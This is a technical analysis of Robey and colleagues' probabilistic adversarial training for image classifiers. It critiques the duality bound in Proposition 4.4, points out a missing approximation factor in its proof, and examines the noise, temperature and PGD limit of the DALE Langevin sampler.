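Perturbing each input by a random δ changes the data distribution, so choosing λ amounts to choosing a new data distribution. If Δ limits each change to ε, the attacker can reach exactly the distributions obtained by moving each input by at most ε and keeping its label. In optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, these are the distributions within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the data. This distance depends on the longest move, however much probability moves that far. The robust loss is the largest ordinary loss over this set of distributions.

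The set includes distributions that concentrate probability on single points, so the difficulty with densities doesn't arise. If the loss is continuous and Δ is closed and bounded, the equality is exact and some distribution attains the maximum. The worst δ for each data point must also be a measurable function of that point, which the same conditions ensure. For the error rate, which jumps between 0 and 1, densities can miss the worst case entirely. If a classifier makes a mistake only when δ is exactly 1, every density gives an expected error of 0, but the attacker's success rate is 100%.

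Much of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains models against the worst of a set of data distributions, limits the average distance that inputs move instead of the longest. An attacker with an average budget of 0.03 may leave 97% of the inputs alone and move the other 3% by 1. With the same budget, the worst loss under the average limit is at least as high as the robust loss and usually higher, so the two problems are not equivalent. Robey and colleagues list distributionally robust optimisation among the methods that follow from suboptimal choices of λ. This understates the connection for the longest-distance version, which is the same problem as robust training once λ may have atoms. It also doesn't fit the average-distance version, whose λ can put probability on perturbations outside Δ.

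A further account treats training as a game in which one player picks the classifier and the other picks λ. Proposition 3.1 concerns a game where the attacker moves second and knows the classifier. If the attacker has to commit to λ before the classifier is chosen, the value can only fall, and the two orders of play need not agree. Suppose there are two perturbations and two classifiers:

| Classifier | Loss at δ₁ | Loss at δ₂ |
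|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

An attacker who moves second always causes a loss of 1. An attacker who moves first can do no better than to choose each perturbation half the time, which gives either classifier an expected loss of 0.5. The gap of 0.5 closes if the other player may also randomise between A and B. It also closes, as in the earlier constrained problems, if the loss is convex in the output and the class contains the average of the two classifiers. General minimax theorems typically guarantee that there is no gap when the loss is convex in the choice of classifier and linear in λ, and both players' sets of choices are convex, with at least one compact. The loss is always linear in λ, but convexity in the choice of classifier fails for networks of a fixed size.

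The game also shows why no fixed λ, however well chosen, can replace an attack. Against the attacker's best fixed mixture, A and B perform equally well, and a learner who settles on either is wrong every time once the attacker responds. The formula in Proposition 3.2 avoids this because it depends on the current classifier's loss, so a training method that uses it has to draw new perturbations each time the classifier changes.

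## The robust problem with an accuracy constraint and its guarantee

A distribution over perturbations is a way to compute the robust loss. It doesn't prevent adversarial training from lowering accuracy on clean data. For that, Robey and colleagues add a constraint:

$$P^\star=\min_\theta\ R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\theta)\le\rho$$

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],\qquad C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\big]$$

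The problem is to minimize the robust loss *R* over classifiers whose nominal loss *C* is at most the constraint level ρ. In an earlier robustness experiment, Chamon and Ribeiro instead minimized the nominal loss and constrained the attacked loss.

The constraint matters only for small ρ. If Δ contains the zero perturbation, a classifier's robust loss is at least its nominal loss. So if ρ is at least the lowest robust loss in the class, the most robust classifier already satisfies the constraint, and the problem is ordinary adversarial training.

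The constraint limits the average loss to ρ, which limits accuracy only indirectly. With cross-entropy, a classifier that misclassifies an input gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss on that input is at least 0.69. The error rate is therefore at most ρ/0.69, which is 14% for ρ = 0.1 but 72% for ρ = 0.5. Trained classifiers usually have much lower error rates than this bound.

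### A weight that training adjusts

The dual problem on *N* training examples is

$$\hat D^\star=\max_{\nu\ge0}\ \min_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n+\delta),y_n\big)+\nu\big(\ell(f_\theta(x_n),y_n)-\rho\big)\Big]$$

For a fixed ν, the term −νρ is constant, so the inner minimisation is ordinary training with a penalty. With ν = 1 the two losses have equal weight, as in the objective that Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014. The difference is that here the outer maximisation chooses ν.

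Suppose a single setting *s* between 0 and 1 makes a classifier more robust and less accurate. Its nominal loss is $0.2+0.4s^2$ and its robust loss is $0.7+0.8(1-s)^2$. Equal weights lead to *s* = 2/3 and a nominal loss of 0.378. The weight that keeps the nominal loss at a given limit depends strongly on the limit:

| Limit ρ | Weight ν | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.90 |
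| 0.22 | 6.9 | 1.18 |

A different dataset or network would have different curves and therefore different weights, and the dual method finds these weights during training. Someone still has to choose ρ, but ρ is in the units of the loss they want to control.

Robey and colleagues are only partly right here to object that, with a fixed penalty, only the weighted sum of the losses is sure to generalize. They assume that each of the two losses, taken separately, is close to its true value for every classifier in the class, so both terms of a fixed penalty generalize too. However, a fixed penalty does not ensure that the nominal loss is below ρ, even on the training data.

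### Proposition 4.4

The guarantee for the dual method, Proposition 4.4, has these assumptions:

- The loss takes values between 0 and *B*, is *M*-Lipschitz and is convex in the classifier's output.
- For every weighted average of two classifiers in the class, some classifier in the class has outputs within α of that average at every input, including perturbed inputs.
- Some classifier in the class has a true nominal loss below ρ − *M*α.
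- With probability 1 − δ, the robust loss on the sample is within $\zeta_R$ of its true value for every classifier at once. The same holds for the nominal loss with an error $\zeta_N$. Both errors shrink as the sample grows.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − 5δ,

$$\big|P^\star-\hat D^\star\big|\ \le\ M\alpha+(1+\bar\nu)\max(\zeta_R,\zeta_N)$$

where $\bar\nu$ is the larger of the optimal weights of the sampled dual and the true dual. In addition, at the optimal weight of the sampled dual, at least one minimiser of the sampled Lagrangian has a true nominal loss of at most $\rho+\zeta_N$.

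The bound is useful only if $\bar\nu$ is not too large. Robey and colleagues limit it with an interpolating classifier, one whose nominal loss is zero. Let θ′ be its parameters. It meets the limit with a margin of ρ, so the argument behind the earlier bound of *B*/*g*, for a margin *g*, gives

$$\nu^\star\ \le\ \frac{R(\theta')}{\rho}$$

Interpolating classifiers usually have little robustness, so *R*(θ′) may be large. If it is 5 and ρ = 0.5, then ν* is at most 10. With $\bar\nu=10$, *M* = 1, α = 0.01 and both sampling errors equal to 0.02, the proposition gives

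$$0.01+11\times0.02=0.23$$

Most of this comes from sampling, and the weight multiplies it.

No network reaches a cross-entropy of exactly zero, but the argument works for any classifier that satisfies the constraint with room to spare. If its nominal loss is *c* < ρ and the lowest robust loss in the class, which is the dual function at ν = 0, is $R_{\min}$, then

$$\nu^\star\ \le\ \frac{R-R_{\min}}{\rho-c}$$

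where *R* is its robust loss. A moderately robust classifier often gives a better bound than an interpolating one. For example, with *c* = 0.4, *R* = 1.5, $R_{\min}$ = 1.2 and ρ = 0.5, the optimal weight is at most 3, and the error in the example falls from 0.23 to 0.09. The same argument on the training data bounds the weight of the sampled dual. There, large networks really can bring the nominal loss close to zero.

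The choice *M* = 1 is optimistic if the classifier's outputs are probabilities, as Robey and colleagues define them. The cross-entropy loss −log *p* has a slope of magnitude 1/*p*, which is 148 at a loss of 5 (*p* = 0.0067). An α of 0.01 would then contribute up to 1.48 to the bound. If the theorem instead applies to the network's scores before they are converted to probabilities, *M* is at most 2, but α then measures differences between scores, which can be much larger than differences between probabilities.

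### The proof, and a missing factor

The proof starts from a convex problem. As in early 2021, let the learner use any function φ in the convex hull of the class, and lower the limit on the nominal loss to ρ − *M*α. The robust loss is convex in φ, because the largest of several convex functions is convex, and the third assumption supplies a strictly feasible classifier. By Slater's condition the duality gap is zero, and if $\tilde P$ is the optimal value and $\tilde\nu$ the optimal weight,

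$$\tilde P=\min_\phi\Big\{R(\phi)+\tilde\nu\big(C(\phi)-\rho+M\alpha\big)\Big\}$$

This step uses ordinary convex duality. Robey and colleagues describe their approach as drawing on non-convex duality, but Proposition 4.4 doesn't use the non-convex theorem of early 2021, whose argument fails for a robust loss. The guarantee therefore covers cross-entropy but not the error rate.

The next step goes back from functions to networks. As before, the network within α of the optimal function φ meets the original limit ρ. Its robust loss is at most *M*α higher than that of φ, which requires comparing the two at the perturbation that is worst for the network. The published proof compares them at the perturbation that is worst for φ, which bounds the difference in the wrong direction, but the assumption covers every input, so the conclusion holds. Hence

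$$P^\star\le\tilde P+M\alpha$$

For the dual value over networks, $D^\star$, the argument of early 2021 gives the lower bound

$$D^\star\ \ge\ \min_\phi\Big\{R(\phi)+\tilde\nu\big(C(\phi)-\rho\big)\Big\}\ =\ \tilde P-\tilde\nu M\alpha$$

The last term is there because the convex problem has the lower limit, so its Lagrangian is larger by $\tilde\nu M\alpha$. The published proof has $D^\star\ge\tilde P$ at this point, without that term. With it, the two inequalities combine to

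$$P^\star-(1+\tilde\nu)M\alpha\ \le\ D^\star\ \le\ P^\star$$

and the first part of the bound in Proposition 4.4 becomes $(1+\tilde\nu)M\alpha$ instead of *M*α. In the example, if $\tilde\nu$ is also 10, the total is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33 instead of 0.23.

One could hope that a better proof would rescue the smaller constant, but a small example rules this out. Let the loss be the probability that a classifier gives to the wrong label, so *M* = 1. The attacker can either leave an input alone or apply one fixed shift. Every classifier treats all clean inputs alike and all shifted inputs alike, so two numbers describe it:

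| Classifier | Loss on clean inputs | Loss on shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.1 |

The class consists of A, B and, for every weighted average of A and B, a classifier whose two losses are both 0.01 higher than those of the average. Every average of classifiers in this class is within 0.01 of a member, so α = 0.01. The limit is ρ = 0.04, and the best classifier that meets it has losses of 0.04 and 0.61, so $P^\star=0.61$. The Lagrangians of A and B are 0.9 − 0.04ν and 0.1 + 0.04ν. Their average is 0.5 for every ν, so the smaller of the two is at most 0.5, and the dual value can't exceed 0.5. It reaches 0.5 at ν = 10, so the duality gap is 0.11.

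All inputs in the example are alike, so sample averages are exact and both sampling errors are zero. Proposition 4.4 as published bounds the gap by 0.01, but the gap in the example is 0.11. The corrected bound is (1 + 10) × 0.01 = 0.11, which equals the example's gap, so no smaller bound holds without further assumptions.

The earlier theorems of the same group have the factor:

| Theorem | Compares the dual value with | Approximation term | Closeness of networks to the ideal function |
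|---|---|---|---|
| Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020 | the best function in a convex class | (1 + sum of weights) × *M*κ | at every input |
| *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, early 2021 | the best network | (1 + sum of weights) × *M*α | on average over the data |
| Robey and colleagues, October 2021 | the best network | *M*α as published, (1 + ν̃)*M*α after correction | at every input, including perturbed ones |

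With the correction, and if $\bar\nu$ also bounds $\tilde\nu$, Proposition 4.4 has the same form as the early 2021 theorem, $(1+\bar\nu)(M\alpha+\zeta)$. So in robust training too, the bound on the approximation error is larger when the constraint is harder to meet.

A smaller problem is that the definition of α concerns averages of two classifiers, while the optimal function in the hull may be an average of many. Pairing classifiers up repeatedly still gives a bound, but the bound grows with the number of classifiers. An average of four is within 2α of some member, and an average of 1,024 is within 10α. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* avoids this growth by assuming closeness for the whole closed convex hull. The proof of Proposition 4.4 needs that stronger assumption, or a larger α.

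For models whose scores are linear in the parameters, such as logistic regression or kernel models with fixed features, an average of two models is another model of the same kind. These corrections therefore make no difference, since α = 0 and only the sampling error is left. With a convex loss, the robust problem for such models is already convex in the parameters, although Robey and colleagues describe it as non-convex, and the hard part is finding the worst perturbation.

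### From the true data to a sample

The sampling step is the same as in early 2021, with a separate error for each loss:

$$\big|D^\star-\hat D^\star\big|\ \le\ \zeta_R+\bar\nu\,\zeta_N$$

Robey and colleagues then replace both errors by the larger one, which simplifies the formula but hides a benefit of their set-up. The weight multiplies only the error in the nominal loss, which is usually easier to estimate than the robust loss. If $\zeta_R=0.1$, $\zeta_N=0.01$ and $\bar\nu=3$, the weighted sum of the two errors is 0.13, whereas the published formula gives 0.4. With the robust loss in the constraint, as in the experiments of 2020 and early 2021, a weight of 3 would multiply the larger error and give 0.31. The classifier could also exceed the limit on the constrained loss by 0.1 instead of 0.01.

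The proof of feasibility uses the slope of the sampled dual function. If only one classifier minimises the Lagrangian at some weight, the slope there is that classifier's sampled nominal loss minus ρ. If there are several minimisers, the possible slopes are averages of these differences. Suppose every minimiser at the optimal weight violated the constraint. Then a slightly larger weight would increase the dual function, contradicting optimality. So some minimiser has a sampled nominal loss of at most ρ, and its true nominal loss is at most $\rho+\zeta_N$.

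The argument works because there is only one constraint, but it doesn't bound the robust loss of the classifier it finds. In the example, A and B both minimise the Lagrangian at ν = 10. B violates the limit, and A satisfies it but has a robust loss of 0.9, while the best allowed classifier has 0.61. In general, the robust loss of a feasible minimiser is the dual value plus ν times the amount by which its nominal loss is below ρ, which for A is 0.5 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.9. Proposition 4.4 therefore bounds the optimal value and guarantees a nearly feasible classifier, but it doesn't guarantee a single classifier that is both nearly feasible and nearly optimal. Which minimiser training returns is a separate question, which researchers have studied since 2023.

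### Does the robust loss generalise?

The assumption about $\zeta_R$ is the most demanding in Proposition 4.4. Robey and colleagues note that classical results establish uniform convergence for the nominal loss of many hypothesis classes, including deep networks, but that these results don't imply it for the robust loss.

An extreme case shows how far apart the two can be. Let the clean inputs be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let an attacker add 2 to any input. Every classifier in the class is right on all clean inputs. For every finite set of inputs, the class also contains a classifier that is right on the shifted copies of those inputs and wrong on all other shifted inputs. Every classifier has zero nominal loss, both on the sample and over the true distribution, so $\zeta_N=0$. But for any sample, however large, some classifier has a robust loss of 0 on the sample and a true robust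 loss of 1. A network of fixed size can memorise only a limited number of inputs this way, but a large network can memorise many.

Robey and colleagues cite three papers from 2018 and 2019 as part of "a growing body of evidence" that the assumption holds for deep networks, but they acknowledge that the sample complexity of adversarial learning is an open question. One reason for caution is that adversarially trained networks often do far better on attacked training images than on attacked test images, a problem known as robust overfitting. Uniform convergence requires the two losses to be close for every network in the class, so a large gap for one trained network is enough to show that $\zeta_R$ is large.

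This affects the two conclusions of Proposition 4.4 differently. With a large $\zeta_R$, the dual value on the training data may be far below the best true robust loss, so the bound on the value gives little information. The feasibility claim still holds because it depends only on $\zeta_N$. A practitioner can also check the nominal loss directly on held-out data. The robust loss is harder to check because PGD and sampling both underestimate it. Underestimating it by up to *s* can lower the computed dual value by up to *s*, and held-out data doesn't reveal this error without a stronger attack.

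## The training algorithm: Langevin-type sampling with an adaptive weight

Proposition 4.4 compares the optimal values of the constrained problem and its dual, but it doesn't provide a way to compute either. For that, Robey and colleagues wrote Dual Adversarial Learning (DALE), a training loop that draws random perturbations, updates the classifier on them and adjusts the dual variable ν. Drawing the perturbations is the hard part. The optimal distribution λ* depends on two constants that nobody knows in advance, and when γ is small it gives zero density to almost all of Δ. Robey and colleagues therefore used the over-smoothed density, which is proportional to the loss:

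$$\lambda(\delta)=\frac{\ell(\delta)}{\int_\Delta\ell(\delta')\,d\delta'}$$

For an image, the integral runs over thousands of dimensions, so nobody can compute it either. But it doesn't depend on δ, so it disappears from the gradient of the logarithm:

$$\nabla_\delta\log\lambda(\delta)=\nabla_\delta\log\ell(\delta)$$

Langevin Monte Carlo is a method for sampling from a density that uses only this gradient.

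### Langevin Monte Carlo

The sampler starts at some point and repeats one update:

$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \delta+\eta\,\nabla\log\lambda(\delta)+\sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi$$

Here η is a small step size and ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, drawn anew at each step. The gradient term moves the point towards higher density. Alone, it would bring the point to rest at a peak, but the noise keeps pushing it away. After many small steps, the fraction of time the point has spent in each region is close to that region's probability under the target distribution.

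The factor $\sqrt{2\eta}$ balances the gradient and noise terms. If many points with density $h(\delta)$ move by this rule, the gradient term carries them uphill at the rate $h\,\nabla\log\lambda$, and the noise spreads them toward less crowded regions at the rate $\nabla h$. When $h=\lambda$, these flows cancel because $\lambda\nabla\log\lambda=\nabla\lambda$, so the density stays the same.

The balance is exact only for infinitely small steps. For example, if λ is the standard normal density in one dimension, the gradient of its logarithm is −δ and the update becomes $\delta\leftarrow(1-\eta)\delta+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi$. The variance settles at 1/(1 − η/2), which is about 1.053 for η = 0.1 instead of the correct 1. The usual remedy is a Metropolis–Hastings step, which rejects some updates with a probability chosen to make the long-run distribution exactly λ. DALE omits this step, as do many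 applications of Langevin Monte Carlo.

### Gaussian and Laplace momentum

Robey and colleagues derived their update from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that borrows its equations from mechanics. It gives the point δ a momentum *p* and treats −log λ as the height of a landscape, so that the valleys are where the density is high. The total energy is

$$H(\delta,p)=-\log\lambda(\delta)+K(p)$$

where *K* is the kinetic energy. The point then moves by Hamilton's equations:

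$$\frac{d\delta}{dt}=\frac{\partial K}{\partial p},\qquad\frac{dp}{dt}=\nabla\log\lambda(\delta)$$

This motion conserves energy and preserves volume, so it leaves the joint density $e^{-H}$, the product of λ(δ) and $e^{-K(p)}$, unchanged. If δ has distribution λ, it will therefore still have distribution λ after a sampler draws a random momentum from $e^{-K}$, follows the motion for a while, and discards the momentum.

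A computer follows the motion in steps. The standard leapfrog scheme updates the momentum over half a time step *s*, then moves the position over the whole step. If $K(p)=\|p\|_2^2/2$, the momentum is normal and one step gives

$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \delta+s\Big(p+\tfrac s2\nabla\log\lambda\Big)=\delta+\tfrac{s^2}{2}\nabla\log\lambda+s\,p$$

With η = *s*²/2, this is the Langevin update.

DALE uses a different kinetic energy, $K(p)=\|p\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The momentum then follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal. The derivative of |*p*| is the sign of *p*, so every coordinate moves at the same speed, up or down. One leapfrog step of length *s* = η gives

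$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \delta+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla\log\lambda+\tfrac2\eta\,p\Big)$$

This explains why the noise appears inside the sign in the update that Robey and colleagues print as equation (10):

$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \Pi_\Delta\Big[\delta+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\Big(\nabla_\delta\log\ell_{\text{pert}}+\sqrt{2\eta T}\;\xi\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell_{\text{pert}}$ is the loss that guides the perturbation, ξ has a standard Laplace distribution, and *T* is the temperature, which controls the amount of noise.

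The published noise coefficient doesn't match the derivation. At temperature *T*, the momentum has scale *T*, so the leapfrog step gives a coefficient of 2*T*/η inside the sign function. The published $\sqrt{2\eta T}$ is the coefficient for the Gaussian update, where the noise is not inside a sign function. With η = 2/255 and *T* = 1, the temperature of the over-smoothed density, the coefficient should be 255, but the published formula gives 0.125. The noise is therefore about 2,000 times too weak to produce that density. The appendix also defines the potential as −log λ and then steps up its gradient, which would lead towards low losses. The algorithm itself uses log ℓ and steps in the right direction.

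### Projection onto the perturbation set

The noise can carry δ out of Δ, so each update ends with the projection $\Pi_\Delta$, as in PGD. In *Sampling from a log-concave distribution with Projected Langevin Monte Carlo*, Bubeck, Eldan and Lehec (2015) proved that this combination samples from a density on a bounded convex set in polynomial time, provided that the density is log-concave and its logarithm is smooth. For a uniform density in *n* dimensions, their bound on the number of steps grows as *n*⁷, apart from logarithmic factors. For the 3,072 values of a small colour image, *n*⁷ is about 2.6 × 10²⁴. This is only an upper bound, and their preliminary experiments suggested much better performance, but DALE takes at most 20 steps per image in its published experiments.

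A density is log-concave if its logarithm is a concave function, which rules out separate peaks. For a linear classifier with two classes, the cross-entropy loss satisfies this condition. But the worst perturbation for such a classifier is a corner of Δ that anyone can write down, so nobody needs a sampler. With three classes the condition already fails. Let a perturbation of size *t* raise the score of one wrong class by *t* and lower the score of the other by *t*, while the score of the correct class stays at zero. The loss is

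$$\log\big(1+e^{t}+e^{-t}\big)$$

The loss is 1.10 at *t* = 0 and 5.01 at *t* = ±5. The attacker can push the input towards either wrong class, and a region of low loss lies between the two peaks. Deep networks can have many such peaks, so the theorem doesn't cover the case that DALE was designed for.

Projection also changes the distribution of the samples. A coordinate that steps past the limit ε is set to ε, so a perturbation can land exactly on a corner of Δ. The samples then have positive probability on single points, which no density in Propositions 3.1 and 3.2 allows. This is not a drawback for an attack, because the worst perturbation often lies on the boundary.

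*In-and-Out* (2024), a paper on sampling from convex bodies, cites several kinds of sampler that avoid the pile-up on the boundary. Penalised Langevin methods replace the hard boundary with a density that falls off steeply outside Δ, so samples can lie slightly outside. Mirror Langevin methods take their steps in other coordinates. For the pixel-wise limit, one can write δ = ε tanh(*z*), so that every value of *z* gives a perturbation inside Δ. Riemannian Hamiltonian methods adapt the steps to the position, for example by shortening them near the boundary. None of these methods makes it easier to cross a region of low density between two peaks.

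### One round of DALE

DALE starts with ν = 0 and repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of *m* training examples and give each a starting perturbation $\delta_i$.
2. Update every $\delta_i$ with *L* projected Langevin steps, holding the classifier fixed.
3. Update the classifier, holding the perturbations fixed, with a learning rate $\eta_p$:

$$\theta\ \leftarrow\ \theta-\frac{\eta_p}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\nabla_\theta\Big[\ell_{\text{ro}}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),y_i\big)+\nu\,\ell_{\text{nom}}\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)\Big]$$

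4. Update the dual variable, with a step size $\eta_d$:

$$\nu\ \leftarrow\ \Big[\nu+\eta_d\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),y_n\big)-\rho\Big)\Big]_+$$

The formulas allow different losses for guiding the perturbations, for the robust term in training ($\ell_{\text{ro}}$), and for the nominal term, which measures performance on clean data ($\ell_{\text{nom}}$). On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs on the clean and perturbed images for the first two, and cross-entropy for the nominal loss.

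This choice makes DALE similar to TRADES, the penalty method of Zhang and colleagues. TRADES minimises the cross-entropy plus β times the KL divergence, while DALE minimises the KL divergence plus ν times the cross-entropy, which is ν times the TRADES objective with β = 1/ν. The common setting β = 6 therefore corresponds to ν = 1/6. Apart from the noise, DALE differs from TRADES only in that its weight changes during training.

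Using the KL divergence as the robust loss also makes the constraint the only part of the problem that refers to the labels. A classifier that gives the same output for every input has zero KL divergence, so it minimises the robust term but is useless. On ten equally common classes, its cross-entropy is at least log 10, or about 2.30, so any constraint level ρ below that excludes it. With cross-entropy as the robust loss, a large ρ leaves ordinary adversarial training. Proposition 4.4 doesn't strictly apply to the KL divergence, because it concerns a loss that compares an output with a label. However, the convexity step in its proof still works, because the KL divergence is jointly convex in the two outputs.

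Since ν starts at zero, the first updates use no labels. An untrained network has a cross-entropy of about 2.3, so with ρ = 0.8 and $\eta_d$ = 0.001, ν rises by about 0.0015 per update and would need about 110 updates to reach 1/6. In a CIFAR-10 training run that Robey and colleagues describe, the constraint also fails at first and ν grows. After several epochs, the nominal loss drops below ρ and ν decreases, which shifts the emphasis back to the robust loss.

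The printed formula for ν averages the loss over all *N* training examples. If the algorithm updated ν only once per epoch, ν could hardly exceed 0.01 after several epochs, and a weight that small probably would not enforce the constraint. The experiments probably updated ν more often, using an estimate from the current batch. A small $\eta_d$ also helps there, because it averages out batch noise.

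The main settings were as follows.

| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change per pixel | 0.3 | 8/255 (about 0.031) |
| Noise coefficient $\sqrt{2\eta T}$ | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate for θ | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Step size for ν | not given | 0.001 |
| Epochs | 50 | 200 |

Robey and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, longer than usual, so that ν would settle before they first reduced the learning rate at epoch 150. They advise making $\eta_d$, the step size for ν, much smaller than the step size for θ. DALE removes the need to tune a penalty weight, but it adds $\eta_d$ and *T*, and ρ still has to be chosen. For MNIST, they recommend ρ = 0.1 in their notes on hyperparameters, although their reported results use values from 0.5 to 1.0.

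Robey notes in his dissertation that the algorithm also works with the two losses exchanged, so that it minimizes the nominal loss subject to a limit on the robust loss. The update of ν would then depend on the sampled perturbations. If these were weaker than the worst case, the measured robust loss would be too low, and ν would stop rising while the true robust loss was still above its limit.

### Temperature, and PGD as the limit

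In the Gaussian version, a temperature *T* multiplies the variance of the noise by *T*. The balance between the gradient and the noise then holds for a different density,

$$\lambda_T(\delta)\ \propto\ \ell(\delta)^{1/T}$$

Lower temperatures concentrate the samples on high losses. In the example with loss δ on $[0,1]$, *T* = 1 gives the over-smoothed density and an expected loss of 2/3. With *T* = 0.1, the density is proportional to $\delta^{10}$ and the expected loss is 11/12. Since $\ell^{1/T}=e^{(\log\ell)/T}$, the density proportional to $\ell^{1/T}$ is also the one that the entropic regulariser of Dong and colleagues would produce if the attacker maximised the logarithm of the loss, with *T* as the weight on the entropy.

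In high dimensions the temperature has to be far lower. In the earlier example, where the loss is an average over 3,072 coordinates, reaching an expected loss of 0.9 requires a temperature of about 0.00004, which means raising the loss to the power 28,000.

As *T* goes to zero, the noise vanishes from equation (10) and leaves

$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \Pi_\Delta\big[\delta+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log\ell\big)\big]$$

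The gradient of log ℓ is the gradient of ℓ divided by ℓ, and ℓ is positive, so both have the same sign in every coordinate. With cross-entropy as the loss, the update is exactly PGD. A single step of size ε from the unperturbed image is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). These limits depend on the sign. In their pseudocode, Robey and colleagues print the update without one:

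$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \Pi_\Delta\big[\delta+\eta\,\nabla_\delta\log\ell_{\text{pert}}+\sqrt{2\eta T}\;\xi\big]$$

At zero temperature this is plain gradient ascent on log ℓ, which is neither FGSM nor PGD with sign steps.

A sampler that uses the KL divergence as its loss has to start from a random point. At δ = 0 the two outputs are equal, so the divergence and its gradient are both zero, and the logarithm of the divergence is minus infinity.

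### Which distribution does DALE sample?

Robey and colleagues tried noise coefficients from 0.000001 to 0.1 and found that robustness began to decline above 0.0001. The values they chose for CIFAR-10 and MNIST are each about 0.3% of the largest pixel change allowed for that dataset. The effect of this noise depends on where it is added in the update, as a rough calculation shows.

Suppose the loss on a CIFAR-10 image rises from 0.5 at the unperturbed image to 3 at the worst corner of Δ, and that all 3,072 values in the image contribute equally. The logarithm of the loss then rises by 1.79, so its gradient is about 0.019 in each coordinate. Let η be 2/255, the step size that Robey and colleagues used for PGD.

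If the noise is inside the sign, as in equation (10), noise of size 0.0001 is added to a gradient of 0.019 and reverses its sign with probability $\tfrac12e^{-186}$, which is effectively zero. Only coordinates with gradients of about 0.0001 or less move at random. The sampler is then PGD on the logarithm of the loss, and any noticeable randomness comes from the starting point. Even that randomness mostly disappears, because the interval for each coordinate is only eight steps wide. After ten steps, any coordinate whose gradient has kept the same sign is exactly on the boundary, wherever it started.

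Without the sign, as in the pseudocode, the gradient step is 0.00015 and the noise is about as large, so the noise matters. But ten steps move the perturbation only about 5% of the way to the boundary and raise the loss from 0.5 to 0.54. Training on such weak perturbations would be unlikely to produce the robustness in the published results. Robey and colleagues must have used the sign or a much larger step. Their statement that DALE approaches FGSM and PGD is consistent with using the sign.

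The temperature also puts DALE's settings near the worst-case end of the range, although its derivation starts from the over-smoothed density. A coefficient of 0.0001 and a step of 2/255 imply *T* = 6.4 × 10⁻⁷, so a Gaussian sampler would target a density proportional to the loss raised to the power 1.6 million. In the example with 3,072 averaged coordinates, exact samples from this density have an expected loss of 0.998, close to the worst case of 1.

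Adding a Metropolis–Hastings step would not make the algorithm sample from the intended density. The step tends to reject a move whose reverse is unlikely, unless the density rises enough to compensate. Because the noise is inside the sign, the algorithm almost always steps uphill and almost never steps back. With the over-smoothed density as the target, the correction would therefore reject almost every move and leave δ near where it started. Sampling from that density would require much more noise, and the resulting perturbations would be little better than uniform noise.

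Low temperatures also stop the sampler from visiting several peaks. In the three-class example, the loss at the peaks is 4.6 times the loss in the middle. The density at the peaks is almost four million times higher than in the middle at *T* = 0.1, and about 10⁶⁶ times higher at *T* = 0.01. A chain of ten or twenty steps stays on the side where it started. Random starts can still reach both peaks, but PGD can use random starts too.

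Robey and colleagues projected the MNIST perturbations from the last training iteration onto the two directions in which the images vary most. DALE's perturbations varied less along the second direction than those of PGD and FGSM, which they interpreted as a sign that DALE's perturbations were stronger. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the loss that guides the perturbation. If DALE used the KL divergence in this experiment and PGD used cross-entropy, the plots would differ even at zero temperature. None of the reported comparisons removes only the noise.

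### The convergence argument

DALE alternates between lowering the Lagrangian in θ and raising it in ν. Robey and colleagues first analyse convergence in the simplest case, where the loss is convex in θ, as in logistic regression. Stochastic gradient descent then converges if the gradient estimates are unbiased. Omitting the Metropolis–Hastings step biases the samples and therefore the gradients. But if the density is log-concave, the sampler can approximate it arbitrarily closely with small enough steps and long enough runs, and training converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum.

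The paper gives the softmax output of a convolutional network as an example of a log-concave function. The logarithm of a softmax output is concave in the network's scores, but it isn't generally concave in the perturbation, because the scores of a convolutional network are not linear in the pixels. The density is also proportional to the loss, not the softmax output, and the three-class example shows that the loss can fail to be log-concave even when the scores are linear.

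Even with perfect sampling, the gradient would have another source of bias. DALE computes the gradient in θ as if the perturbations were fixed, although their distribution depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this for a worst-case perturbation, provided that it is unique, because the gradient of the maximum loss is then the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. The over-smoothed density doesn't maximise any objective that would let the theorem apply.

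Take two perturbations that are equally likely under uniform noise, with losses 1 + θ and 3 − 0.2θ, and start at θ = 0. Raising θ lowers the worst loss. It also lowers the expected loss under over-smoothed sampling, from 2.500 at θ = 0 to 2.473 at θ = 0.1. The sampler draws the first perturbation a quarter of the time and the second three quarters of the time, so with the draws held fixed the average gradient is

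$$\tfrac14(1)+\tfrac34(-0.2)=0.1$$

The gradient is positive, so the update lowers θ, and both the expected loss and the worst loss go up. If the sampler raises the loss to the power 10, it draws the second perturbation almost every time. The average gradient is then close to −0.2, so θ moves in the right direction. The low temperature therefore makes DALE's gradient more accurate, even though it departs from DALE's derivation.

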